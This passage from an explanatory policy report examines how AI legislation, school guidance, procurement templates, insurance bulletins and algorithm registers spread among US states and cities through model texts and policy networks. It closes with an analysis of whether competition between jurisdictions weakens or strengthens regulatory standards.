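The similarity test can miss real borrowing. Maroney acknowledged receiving Workday's draft, and The Record found key language in the Connecticut bill that was nearly verbatim, but the bill did not reach the ten-sentence threshold. This may be because the team analysed only the latest version of each bill, and amendments could have replaced the original wording. The team also shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping only the passages around AI terms, on average 23% of the text. The test would therefore have missed a borrowed enforcement clause far from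 any of those terms.

Close paraphrases also go undetected. Suppose a model bill contains the sentence "A deployer shall complete an impact assessment before using the tool." A drafter could rewrite it as "Before any company puts such software to work, it must study and record the likely effects on people." The duty is nearly the same, but the two sentences share too little wording to meet the 80% threshold.

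Other edits change the law but still pass the test. If the drafter replaces "shall" with "may", the duty becomes optional, yet the sentence still scores above 90%. If the drafter adds "unless it has fewer than 50 employees" to the end, the sentence scores 100% because the longer version contains all of the original. A high score shows that wording was copied, but somebody still has to read the bill to learn whether the protection was kept. The program is therefore better at finding bills that deserve a close reading than at measuring dilution, the loss of binding duties as a rule is copied or amended. Pham and colleagues also recommend using it to find such bills, and say that it should not replace review by legal experts.

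Ideas can also spread without shared wording, since a legislator could follow the CWA's principles in a bill written in entirely different words. Enacted laws serve as models too. Many state bills on hiring software follow the template of New York City's law, with disclosures and bias audits or impact assessments, according to MultiState's *Employment & AI*. One of them, a 2024 bill in the New York legislature, would have required employers with at least 100 employees to assess their hiring tools and notify candidates. Pham and colleagues searched for only three model texts, so their matches do not include bills that borrowed from this law or from another state's.

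The low match rate is thus a minimum for three particular texts. Statistical work can also miss copying. Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that states were more likely to adopt AI laws after neighbouring or politically similar states had done so, yet Workday's wording appeared in New York, Illinois and California within six weeks. Both findings can be true because they cover different years and the statistical model counted only adopted laws, which most of these bills never became. A company's lobbyist or a sponsor's contacts may also spread wording between states that don't border each other.

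### How a template reached school guidance

State education departments have borrowed more openly than legislatures. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collects the non-binding AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued for school districts and teachers. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes a toolkit with template wording. Wyoming uses the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapt it.

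The researchers measured shared text in two ways. First, they found 6,239 ten-word sequences that appeared in more than one document. These sequences overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, and about 70 such passages would produce the total. Second, they used a language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. Sentences with similar meanings receive similar numbers even if their wording differs, so this method can find paraphrases that exact matching would miss. At the strictest setting, which picks out almost verbatim copies, they found 88 shared sentences.

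States also borrowed from each other, though less often. Memon and colleagues found 61 citations of other states' work, by 21 of the 36 departments. Most only pointed readers to that work, and in just eight cases a department reused specific material and said so. Wisconsin, for example, labels a passage as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Carolina's plan for introducing AI is the basis for part of North Dakota's guidance. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, which all published early, were among the most cited. The paper discloses that Memon helped write Washington's guidance.

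Similar needs do not explain the resemblance well. The researchers tested whether the topics a state covered were related to its population, school spending, internet access or politics. The only clear link was that states whose guidance discussed Native communities had more Native students. States in the same region did not draw on more similar sources than distant states did. But some of the agreement does come from shared legal duties. Nearly every document covers data privacy, and the most cited source is a federal law on student records.

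School authorities can in turn copy text from their state. Ohio supplies a template policy for its schools, and Alabama's guidance includes a paragraph with a blank for the name of the local school authority. An authority that fills in the blank turns voluntary guidance into a commitment to keep a register of AI systems that break the rules, and of the people responsible for dealing with them.

Memon and colleagues describe departments' reliance on TeachAI and similar groups as "soft" outsourcing, since departments use these groups' expertise without hiring them. This probably saved small departments months of work, but it also lets a few organisations shape what children in many states hear about AI, while few of the people affected take part. Only five states named students among the contributors to their guidance, and none named parents.

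### What a resolution can do

Resolutions usually do not bind the public, but they are quicker to pass than laws and easier for opponents to tolerate, so campaign groups often ask for one first. Resolutions can still have practical effects, mainly on the governments that pass them.

A council can use a resolution to instruct its staff. In early 2026 the city council of Austin, Texas, directed the city manager to draft an ordinance on surveillance technology by April, according to Stateside Associates' *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance*. The council asked for provisions on facial recognition and for public policies that describe each use of the technology and the data it may collect. The resolution did not itself limit what the police could buy or record, which would require the ordinance.

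A legislature can also use a resolution to put a position on record. In 2025 New Jersey's legislators urged generative AI companies to make voluntary commitments to protect employees who report wrongdoing, as the Cato Institute noted. A company that ignored the request would face no penalty, and an employee it dismissed would gain no new claim in court. But campaigners can quote the resolution when they ask for a law, and companies can see from it what legislators may demand next. Louisiana's House Resolution 320, from the same year, concerned training on AI in state education agencies, according to Government Technology (2025).

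Resolutions can distort counts of AI legislation. Parinandi and colleagues studied two California resolutions and one from Delaware alongside ordinary bills. The 1,804 bills in the ACLU and Brown study include a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural competition. The researchers' keyword search picked it up, and their software classified it under education.

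Resolutions and ordinances often open with recitals, paragraphs beginning with "whereas" that give the reasons for acting. Recitals impose no duties, but they can help a text spread. A model ordinance banning facial recognition in ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* has recitals about civil rights, racial bias and constant monitoring. The last recital cites the growing number of other governments that have banned the technology, "including Oakland, Berkeley, and San Francisco", and puts the total at more than half a dozen US cities.

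The list of earlier adopters gives a council a reason to join that does not depend on results. It names cities that passed a ban but does not show whether police there stopped using the technology or how crime changed. It therefore encourages emulation, one of the mechanisms of diffusion, though a careful council could contact those cities to ask about results. The list can also go out of date, because a city that adopts the text keeps the three names in its own ordinance even if one of those cities later changes its law.

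The binding provisions, which follow the recitals, bar city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using facial recognition or information derived from it. If a department receives such information by accident, it must log the event and send the log to the council within seven days. Anyone may sue the city to stop a violation, and a winning plaintiff recovers legal costs. Courts and other bodies under the city's authority may not accept evidence gathered in violation of the ban. A council could pass the recitals alone as a resolution, which would put it on record against facial recognition but leave its police free to use it.

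The model also contains small errors that could reveal copying, as the errors in Venezuela's tax blacklist did. One recital lacks a verb after "the City Council", and two paragraphs are labeled (b). The recitals also refer to Californians and the California constitution, so a council in another state would have to change those references.

### Bills that create a committee

Legislatures can also respond to AI by ordering a study. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and confidently identified 3,124 as AI-related. They used a large language model, with human checks, to classify each bill as regulatory, promotional or procedural. Of these, 61.7% were regulatory and one in four was purely procedural, creating only a task force, study or report.

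The ACLU and Brown team reached a similar figure with a different method. Its software sorted bills by vocabulary and put 409 of the 1,564 state bills (26%) in a group about task forces, along with 122 of the 240 bills in Congress (about half). Both methods suggest that counting every state AI bill as a safeguard overstates the total by at least a quarter. The remaining bills need checking too, since a regulatory bill may contain weak duties or never pass.

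Committees are popular partly because they impose few obligations and let a sponsor show concern about AI without choosing between companies and their critics. Legislators who know little about the subject can also use a committee to learn before they write rules. Commissions and study groups were among the main subjects of the state AI bills enacted from 2019 to 2024, according to Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU).

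It is much less clear whether the committees then lead to laws. Parinandi and colleagues examined how individual legislators voted and found that members of the standing committee responsible for a consumer protection bill were more likely to vote for it. *Regulating AI* relies on this study when it cites a link between committees and consumer protection laws, but the study did not test for that link. Standing committees handle ordinary legislation, and none of the study's models includes whether a state had an AI task force, so the finding doesn't show what task forces achieve.

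Many of the committee reports that *Regulating AI* analysed mainly call for more deliberation, more data or another committee. Connecticut's group recommended a permanent advisory committee. Georgia's urged the legislature to keep monitoring AI and updating state law, without identifying which laws. Others were more specific. Texas's, for example, proposed compulsory risk assessments for high-risk AI in government and business. Vermont's task force advised in 2020 against any new AI regulations at that time, but legislators there later introduced a bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems.

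Committees can also pass on their participants' views. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The 18 reports consistently discussed AI's benefits more fully than its risks. None considered AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research documents the study used for comparison. A legislator who relied on such a report would find material on bias and privacy, but little on the dangers that laws on the most capable models address.

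Even a real correlation between committees and laws would be hard to interpret, since states whose leaders already want to regulate AI are more likely to set up a committee. A law can also come before a committee. Colorado enacted its AI law in 2024 and set up a task force the same year. In 2025, the task force reported that the law needed a more specific definition of the decisions it covers.

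## What do policy networks and regional consortia add?

A policy network is a lasting set of officials, experts or advocates who exchange texts and advice across jurisdictions. A regional consortium is a network of governments or public agencies with some formal organisation. A model bill can spread without either, but a legislator who receives it that way has only the text and its author's account of it.

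Members of a network who meet every few weeks can ask colleagues how a clause worked after it passed, agree on a definition of "AI system" before each of them writes a rule, and read one another's drafts. Officials who act early earn standing among their peers, which gives the others a reason to follow. Agencies that buy the same products can make the same demands of a vendor that might ignore a single town. Most of this helps officials learn, but the desire for standing encourages emulation, so a network can speed up both careful and careless copying.

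### Legislators who compare notes

The largest network of legislators on AI, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, began with James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator who had considered Workday's draft. Pluribus News reported that Maroney first described the plan in May 2023, and that more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. By October 2024 the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the think tank that organised its meetings. Outside experts attended the open sessions, and only lawmakers and their staff attended the closed ones. A steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy regulator chose the topics.

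The group's members agreed more readily on principles than on bill text. In IAPP's open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, 62 legislators from 32 states backed strong privacy laws, human oversight of important decisions, and people's right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them. They planned to release draft model bills by early January 2025, but said that a draft by some members did not commit the rest.

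The bills that followed shared a design in which developers would give information about their systems to the organisations using them, which would then assess the systems for bias. According to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, the bills annoyed both free-market and consumer groups. Free-market critics feared that they would slow innovation. Consumer groups objected that every bill waived its requirements where there was "sufficient human review", which might mean one employee approving whatever the software produced.

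That exemption has much the same effect as Workday's "controlling factor" clause, since both can release a company from its duties when a person is involved. The Record had described Workday's dealings with Maroney, Clyde Shavers of Washington and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California, and all three signed the open letter. Wording could easily have passed between states through such a group, though the overlap in membership does not prove that it did. The clearest adoption is Colorado's 2024 AI law, whose Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, sat on the steering committee.

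The working group depended heavily on its organiser. In February 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum withdrew after opponents of state AI laws accused it of steering those laws. Two months later Maroney told Privacy Daily that the group was "on pause", although the forum had supplied only administrative support (Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025)). In July, after the US Senate dropped its proposed moratorium on state AI rules, members from Texas, Maryland and Vermont were planning to meet again (Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025)). Over 200 lawmakers had taken part, but they lost several months because nobody was arranging meetings. In September Princeton University started a separate State AI Policy Forum, with a steering committee of legislators. It concentrates on "knowledge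 building rather than outcomes" (Kshirsagar's *The State AI Policy Forum* (2025)).

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is less exposed to this problem. It dates from 1975, serves the legislators and staff of every state, and has permanent employees. According to the Cato Institute, it has formed a working group to coordinate approaches to AI and advise legislatures. Its staff counted over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total, and legislators can use this tracking to find bills worth copying. Particular laws are harder to trace to NCSL's advice, because legislators don't have to record where they got a suggestion.

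A much smaller group offers the best evidence that a network can stop a weak clause from spreading. New York Assembly member Alex Bores founded "Frontier AI Legislators", a private chat on the messaging app Signal, in 2025. By March 2026 it had nine members from seven states, who shared bill language and compared what lobbyists had told them, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Bores was working on a New York bill about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, when its section on outside audits came to seem too weak. Other members worried that lobbyists would cite it in other states as the most a law should require. Bores and a co-sponsor removed the section and left the subject for another bill.

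This is the sponsor's account, and nobody can know what other states would have done with the weaker clause. But the reasoning depends on a network, because a legislator working alone would probably judge the clause by its effect in New York, where a weak audit might well be better than none. In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

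On 1 October 2026, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a bipartisan group that would develop an AI framework with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana. Sloan (2026) reported in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* that governors in five states, including Maryland, had issued executive orders or taken other steps on AI in the preceding month.

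### Agencies that buy AI

The GovAI Coalition began with a purchasing problem in San José, California, where vendors hesitated to answer staff questions about privacy and the use of data. Officials elsewhere had the same concerns, so San José called a meeting in November 2023, which about 50 agencies attended. On 13 March 2024 the coalition published its first tools, including AI policy templates and a vendor questionnaire called the AI FactSheet (City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*). Membership has since grown to more than 3,000 people from at least 900 agencies, some of them in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*.

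An agency joins by filling in a form, so these figures measure interest better than practice. The GovAI Coalition (2025) also reports that its members have written AI policies from its templates, shared more than 50 examples of how governments use AI, and submitted over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. These contracts let several governments buy on terms that one of them has negotiated, so a small town can get protections it lacks the lawyers or buying power to win on its own.

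Federal policy also shaped the templates. When the GovAI Coalition released them, it explained that their drafters had aligned them with federal documents of the time, including President Biden's executive order on AI and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not cancel city policies that had borrowed from the order, so copying can keep a federal standard in effect locally after the federal government drops it.

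The FactSheet is a good test of whether a network spreads a practice or only a form to fill in. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers scored the answers to the sheet's 23 open-ended questions from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

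Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets earning the top score. Twenty-two sheets earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those named or alluded to a measure. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. Such a figure is little help to a buyer, since a chatbot that answers 90% of its maker's own questions correctly may do much worse with residents who write in Vietnamese.

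The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, and vendors told the researchers they saw the sheet as a way to stand out from competitors and reach more buyers. Staff who review the sheets mainly check for completeness, not accuracy. Some buyers did not want technical detail, including a city finance specialist who cared only whether the product solved the problem.

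The coalition has spread the practice of asking vendors about their AI systems, but many of the answers lack detail. This may still be an improvement, since Kuehnert and colleagues cite earlier research in which 42 US agencies had no access to basic information about the AI systems they were using. They did not compare vendors who completed a sheet with similar vendors who had not, so the size of any improvement is unknown. They also found that vague answers could start useful conversations. One vendor trusted an agency enough to submit an imperfect answer, and the two then worked together to improve the system.

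Pooled buying power would help more if agencies used it. Each agency decides whether to require the FactSheet for a purchase or only ask for it early on. A vendor that leaves the training data question blank loses little unless many buyers reject the vendor.

### Insurance regulators

State insurance commissioners can do more than city buyers because they license companies and can examine their records. They also have a much older network, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which dates from 1871 and through which they write common standards. According to the NAIC, a committee of 15 states began drafting a bulletin on AI in 2023. The full membership adopted it that December.

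A state's commissioner can send the text in NAIC (2023) to insurers after filling in the state's name and its own versions of five earlier NAIC model laws, on subjects such as unfair trade practices and insurance rates. The text relies on those laws for its authority, so the commissioner doesn't need to ask the legislature for a new statute.

Commissioners who issue the bulletin tell insurers to keep a written programme for any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. Senior managers who answer to the board should run the programme, which should cover software bought from other companies, testing for errors and bias, and notice to customers. The bulletin also lists the documents that examiners may request, and an insurer without a written programme can still expect questions about its AI.

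The duties are weaker than this list suggests. The bulletin "carries no authority", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, and deliberately does not formally define bias or harm. Its central concept, the "adverse consumer outcome", covers only decisions that already violate a state's insurance standards, so it forbids nothing new. Insurers set the strictness of their controls according to their own assessment of the risk. The bulletin therefore mostly adds paperwork to existing law, though examiners can inspect that paperwork.

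The NAIC's model bulletin on insurers' use of AI spread quickly. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it (NAIC, 2026). Twelve of those 25 acted within six months, and 21 by the end of 2024. California, Colorado, New York and Texas had insurance rules or guidance of their own. Adopters include Arkansas and West Virginia, which are Republican-leaning and relatively poor, the kind of state in which Denford and colleagues found little AI legislation. A ready text and a regulator who can act alone seem to make up for much of what such states lack. Members of the drafting committee helped write the text, so some of these adoptions are closer to carrying out an agreement than to copying another state's policy.

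The NAIC does not check whether each state's version contains every element of the model, so some states on the map could have adopted weaker versions. Mondaq's *The implications and scope of the NAIC model bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement in 2025.

In March 2026 regulators went further by testing a common set of questions for insurers about their AI. Florida and Louisiana are among the 12 pilot states listed in Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), though neither had adopted the bulletin or issued the kind of separate rules the NAIC tracks. The practice of examining insurers' AI therefore reached both states before the bulletin did. Pilot regulators met weekly to discuss the answers they expected and to receive training in data science, according to NAIC minutes. In July they planned to tighten the tool's definitions to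 match the bulletin and to survey the participating insurers (NAIC (2026)). Industry groups have criticised the tool heavily (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*), which suggests that they expect it to have more effect than a voluntary questionnaire.

The strongest argument for a network over a model bill is probably that a network can train examiners. But the commissioners took more than two years to move from a shared document to shared examinations, even with a permanent organisation and legal power over the companies.

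Privacy regulators make a similar case for working together. In a letter published by the California Attorney General, they attributed the consistency of state privacy laws to "intentional collaboration among the states" and pointed to a new consortium of regulators from seven states. They were arguing against a federal moratorium, so they had a reason to stress how well the states' laws fit together.

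### City registers and regional bodies abroad

In 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki began publishing algorithm registers, online lists of the algorithms a city uses in its services. Nantes, Antibes, Lyon and other municipalities later started their own, according to Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026). European cities could also compare registers through networks such as Eurocities, an association of large European cities. In 2023 nine cities working through Eurocities published a common set of fields for registers, based on the Amsterdam and Helsinki examples. A city that uses these fields adopts both the idea of a register and a list of questions to answer about each system.

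Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in 2018, and more than 50 cities have joined. Its declaration sets out five general principles, one of which concerns the transparency, accountability and non-discrimination of data, content and algorithms. A city can sign the declaration without changing any system it runs, so a signature alone is weak evidence of what the city does in practice.

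The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is only partly bottom-up, because its members are national governments. Its ministers endorsed a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The guide's four main parts, on internal governance, human involvement, operations, and communication with those affected, match those of Singapore's earlier national framework. Singapore's text thus reached the other members through ASEAN. The guide comes from a group of equals for a ministry in Vietnam or the Philippines, but from above for a city in either country. It has no means of enforcement, so only national law could make it binding.

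Das and Guha offer the broadest test of whether registers with the same name hold the same information. They collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries from national registers and from databases that span several countries. They then reduced the registers' differing questions to 23 comparable fields. The registers have a descriptive core in common, but few ask for information that would help somebody challenge a system:

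| Information requested | Registers or databases that request it |
|---|---|
| System's name and responsible organisation | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, and stage of development or use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Outside evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

Agencies can also leave an inventory's fields blank. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies had filled in only 54.9% of them on average, so a resident could learn less from it than its headings suggest. Argentina's covers five, all complete.

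Das and Guha also tested whether registers that started at about the same time were more alike, as they might be if governments were copying the latest model. They scored each pair by dividing the number of fields that both registers had by the number that at least one had. If one register has ten fields, another has 12, and they share eight, the score is 8/14, or 0.57. Pairs that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the rest averaged 0.504. When the researchers shuffled the starting years at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

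This result does not show that networks have no effect. The test measured closeness in time, not shared network membership, and a government that faithfully copied a five-year-old register would count against convergence. The sample is also small. Das and Guha report 17 "instruments" (registers and databases), but they compared 120 pairs, which is the number that 16 instruments would produce. Most importantly for copying from below, they left out registers that cover a single city, so the study cannot show whether Nantes or Lyon took its fields from Amsterdam, or whether cities in Eurocities ended up with more similar registers than cities outside it. It does show that "AI register" can mean very different things, so a count of governments that have one is a poor measure of how far accountability has spread.

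### Who is invited, and who pays

Those who fund policy networks often have an interest in the rules. More than 90% of the Future of Privacy Forum's funding came from the private sector. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, cited that share with pride in a February 2025 statement defending the forum as non-partisan. He added that government grants had not paid for the working group, that lawmakers set its agenda, and that the forum had played no part in the Texas AI bill, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione had written with help from a conservative think tank. In April, Privacy Daily reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had announced an investigation into whether the forum had used federal grant money to push for AI laws in line with the Biden administration's agenda. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for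 Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* put the forum's description of itself as neutral in quotation marks.

Company funding raises a different worry, that an organiser might favour rules its donors find acceptable. The human-review exemption and the limits on private lawsuits in the group's bills are consistent with that, but also with legislators trying to get a bill past a sceptical governor, as Maroney was in Connecticut. Minutes of the closed sessions might settle the question, but privacy was part of the attraction for lawmakers who wanted to speak frankly. Princeton's forum also gives up transparency for frankness. Its sessions are by invitation, and participants may not attribute what they hear to anybody.

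Some networks include the companies being regulated. In November 2025 the attorneys general of Utah and North Carolina announced a national AI task force in partnership with developers including OpenAI and Microsoft (Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025)). One of its jobs is to develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers. The companies know their systems better than any prosecutor does, but attorneys general also enforce consumer law against them. A company could cite an agreed safeguard as a defence in court, even if the safeguard requires little.

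The Signal group excludes lobbyists and has no Republican members. This helps members trust each other and agree quickly, but it may limit how far their ideas spread. DellaVigna and Kim find that policies now spread mainly between politically similar states, which suggests that a Democratic network will mostly reach states already inclined to act. A group like the NAIC, whose members hold the same office in every state, is better placed to spread policies across party lines.

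GovAI reserves board seats for government members and lets academics and civil society groups co-chair committees, according to the City of San José's *Join the Coalition*. In 2026 San José's council voted to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation for the transition. Macasero reported that the new body plans to raise money from paid events, training and private sponsors. If the sponsors include companies that sell AI to its members, the coalition will be taking money from vendors whose disclosures it is supposed to improve. Publishing rules on who may sponsor it and preventing sponsors from influencing FactSheet reviews would reduce this conflict of interest.

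The people affected by AI systems are the least likely to take part in policy discussions about them. A Maryland bill to set up a working group on AI originally had no seats for public-interest representatives. After civil society groups protested, the state Senate added seats for academics and for non-profits working on civil rights and consumer protection, according to EPIC's *Maryland Legislature Passes AI Working Group Bill After Incorporating Civil Society Feedback* (2025). The civil society groups could object because the membership list was in a public bill. They would not have the same chance to object to a private chat or an invitation-only forum.

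## When does competition between jurisdictions lower standards, and when does it raise them?

Officials who share texts and advice through networks also compete for business. This competition can lead jurisdictions to weaken their rules (a race to the bottom) or strengthen them (a race to the top). Scholars have argued for decades about which is more likely. The answer matters to a legislator who hears that a company will leave over an AI bill, and to a campaigner who hopes that one large state's law will protect people in other states.

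### The case for each race

*The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson 2020) sets out both theories. A race to the bottom can start even when legislators are neither foolish nor corrupt. Each state gains fees, taxes and jobs when a company arrives, so each has a reason to offer slightly looser rules than the others. Once they all do, no state has an advantage and every state has weaker rules.

The best-known example of competition between jurisdictions is company law. An American company can incorporate in a state where it does little business, and its managers usually choose the state. In 1974 the law professor William Cary described a "race for the bottom" led by Delaware. Later scholars argued that states compete by protecting managers from takeovers and shareholders' lawsuits. Incorporations can be a large source of revenue. Company taxes and fees brought Delaware $1.21 billion in 2016, or 31%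 of its net budget revenue.

Defenders of competition reply that companies also suffer from bad rules. Shareholders whose managers cheat them, or employees who live in polluted cities, will press for change or go elsewhere, so a state can attract business by regulating well. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, a study of firms' choices of company law from 1995 to 2013, partly supports both sides. Most firms disliked laws that shield managers, which counts against Cary. But Nevada, whose laws strongly protect managers, still won a sizable share of the market by attracting small firms.

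The two camps also use "top" differently. Some writers mean the most efficient rule, which may be looser than the current one, and others mean the strictest. The second meaning is the relevant one for studying whether protection spreads, but a stricter rule is not always better.

### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B each choose strict or lax rules for a firm that is worth 10 to its host. If the rules differ, the whole firm goes to the laxer state. If they match, the firm splits evenly and each state gains 5. The firm's work harms residents, which reduces a host state's gain by 1 under strict rules and by 4 under lax ones, whether the state hosts half the firm or all of it.

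| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being strict (5 − 1) and 6 by being lax (10 − 4). If B is lax, A gets nothing by being strict, because the firm leaves, and 1 by being lax (5 − 4). A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, though each would get 4 if both were strict. A mutual promise to stay strict would need enforcement, since either state could gain 2 by breaking it. This is the standard argument for letting a higher government set a minimum standard.

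If the firm must instead sell in both states, with the other assumptions unchanged, each state earns 5 from it whatever the rules are. A strict state ends up with 4 and a lax state with 1, regardless of what the other does, so neither has a reason to weaken its rules.

Greater harm from lax rules can also remove the incentive to undercut. If the firm can move but lax rules do the host 7 units of harm instead of 4, a state that undercuts its strict neighbour gets 3, less than the 4 it already had.

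The game assumes that strict rules cost the firm nothing, which biases it against competition. Suppose instead that they reduce the firm's worth from 10 to 2. Two strict states then get nothing each (1 − 1), while two lax states still get 1 each, so competition pushes both towards lax rules and leaves both better off. In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz made the related argument that competition between states over environmental rules distributes industry efficiently.

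Millimet (2014), in *Environmental Federalism*, describes a 1988 model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which states that compete for investment still choose efficient rules. This result requires many jurisdictions, none big enough to affect the general return on investment. Harm must stay within the state that permits it, and governments must know what is good for their residents and pursue it. Other economists have relaxed these assumptions and found that rules can be too lax or too strict. Oates conceded that theory alone could not show whether the resulting losses were small or large.

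### One product for every market

California has long set stricter limits on car emissions than other states. *Trading Up*, a 1995 book by the political scientist David Vogel, called the influence of such standards elsewhere the "California effect". The usual explanation is that making one product that meets the strictest large market's rules can be cheaper than making two versions.

Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 300,000 of them in a strict state. Cleaner equipment costs $100 per car, and producing a second design costs $90 million a year. Making two designs would cost $120 million ($30 million for equipment plus $90 million), while putting the equipment in every car would cost $100 million. The carmaker therefore builds only clean cars, and 700,000 buyers elsewhere get them even though their own laws haven't changed. If the strict state bought only 50,000 cars, two designs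 would cost $95 million and the carmaker would make both. It would also make both if the strict state bought 300,000 cars but the second design cost only $10 million.

Frankenreiter (2022) points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel described a different process, in which companies that already had to meet strict rules in one place lobbied for similar rules in others. The law itself spreads in that case. If companies extend a protection to other states only because a single version costs less to produce, those states gain no law, and a company can withdraw the protection as soon as a second version becomes cheap.

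The best evidence for a California effect comes from cars. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, analysed 129 countries over twenty years and found an apparent race to the top in emission standards, among poor countries as well as rich ones. Saikawa attributes this to countries' efforts to stay competitive in export markets. In developing countries, more foreign investment in the car industry also seems to have made stricter standards more likely, according to *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012).

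The California effect is much weaker for rules on factories. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used data on states' pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. This is unsurprising because a factory in Texas can sell goods in California without meeting California's emissions rules for factories.

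Software is a harder case, and Frankenreiter tested it with privacy policies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and Google and Facebook extended many of its protections to users everywhere. Frankenreiter tracked the policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019 to see whether other companies did the same. Coders checked the policies of 150 randomly chosen American sites against nine of the law's requirements. By October 2018, 52 sites met most of these requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans.

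Cost did not seem to explain why some companies treated everybody alike. If it had, small sites and those with many European visitors would have been the most likely to adopt a single standard. Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, the share of European visitors made no detectable difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everybody alike. Frankenreiter suggests that companies that did so wanted users' trust or hoped to prevent regulation at home. Companies may later withdraw such protection. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let users ask the company to erase their data, but from January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

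The study covers only written policies. Changes to how a site works, such as dropping outside tracking services, may be harder to limit to one continent. Companies may also find it easier to separate Europeans from Americans than Californians from Nevadans, so a state's rules could reach further within the United States than the GDPR did.

### Five conditions

The game and the car example suggest five questions to ask about any rule:

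| Question | Competition tends to weaken rules if | Rules tend to hold or tighten if |
|---|---|---|
| Can the firm leave? | It can move and still reach its customers | It must accept the rules in order to sell |
| Can it split the product by place? | A separate version is cheap | One version is cheaper and the strict market is large |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly people elsewhere | Mostly residents, while outsiders pay for compliance |
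| Is the harm visible? | It is slow, hidden or hard to trace | Voters can see it and know the cause |
| Who is organised to lobby? | Firms that want looser rules | Groups representing those at risk, or firms that already comply |

Harm that crosses borders can lead states to lower their standards even when the firm cannot leave. In the version of the game where the firm earns each state 5, suppose that lax rules also give residents cheaper goods worth 2. If each state bears all its own harm, strict rules still leave it better off, with 4 instead of 3. But if half of each state's harm falls on its neighbour, a state that chooses lax rules gains 2 from cheaper goods and suffers only 1.5 more harm. Both states will then choose lax rules and get 3 each instead of 4.

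Millimet reports some evidence that states ignore harm to their neighbours. David Konisky and Neal Woods counted states' air pollution inspections between 1990 and 2000 and found about 25% fewer in counties on the Canadian border and about 50% fewer in those on the Mexican border. They found no meaningful drop along borders between states, though studies that measured pollution directly found more signs that states ignore this harm.

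A state can also adopt strict rules cheaply when people in other states bear much of the cost. By 1965 California had adopted emission rules for cars, and New York and Pennsylvania were considering them. Carmaking was concentrated in a few other places, so people outside these three states would have paid much of the cost. The industry then supported a federal law on car pollution, mainly to escape the growing number of state rules.

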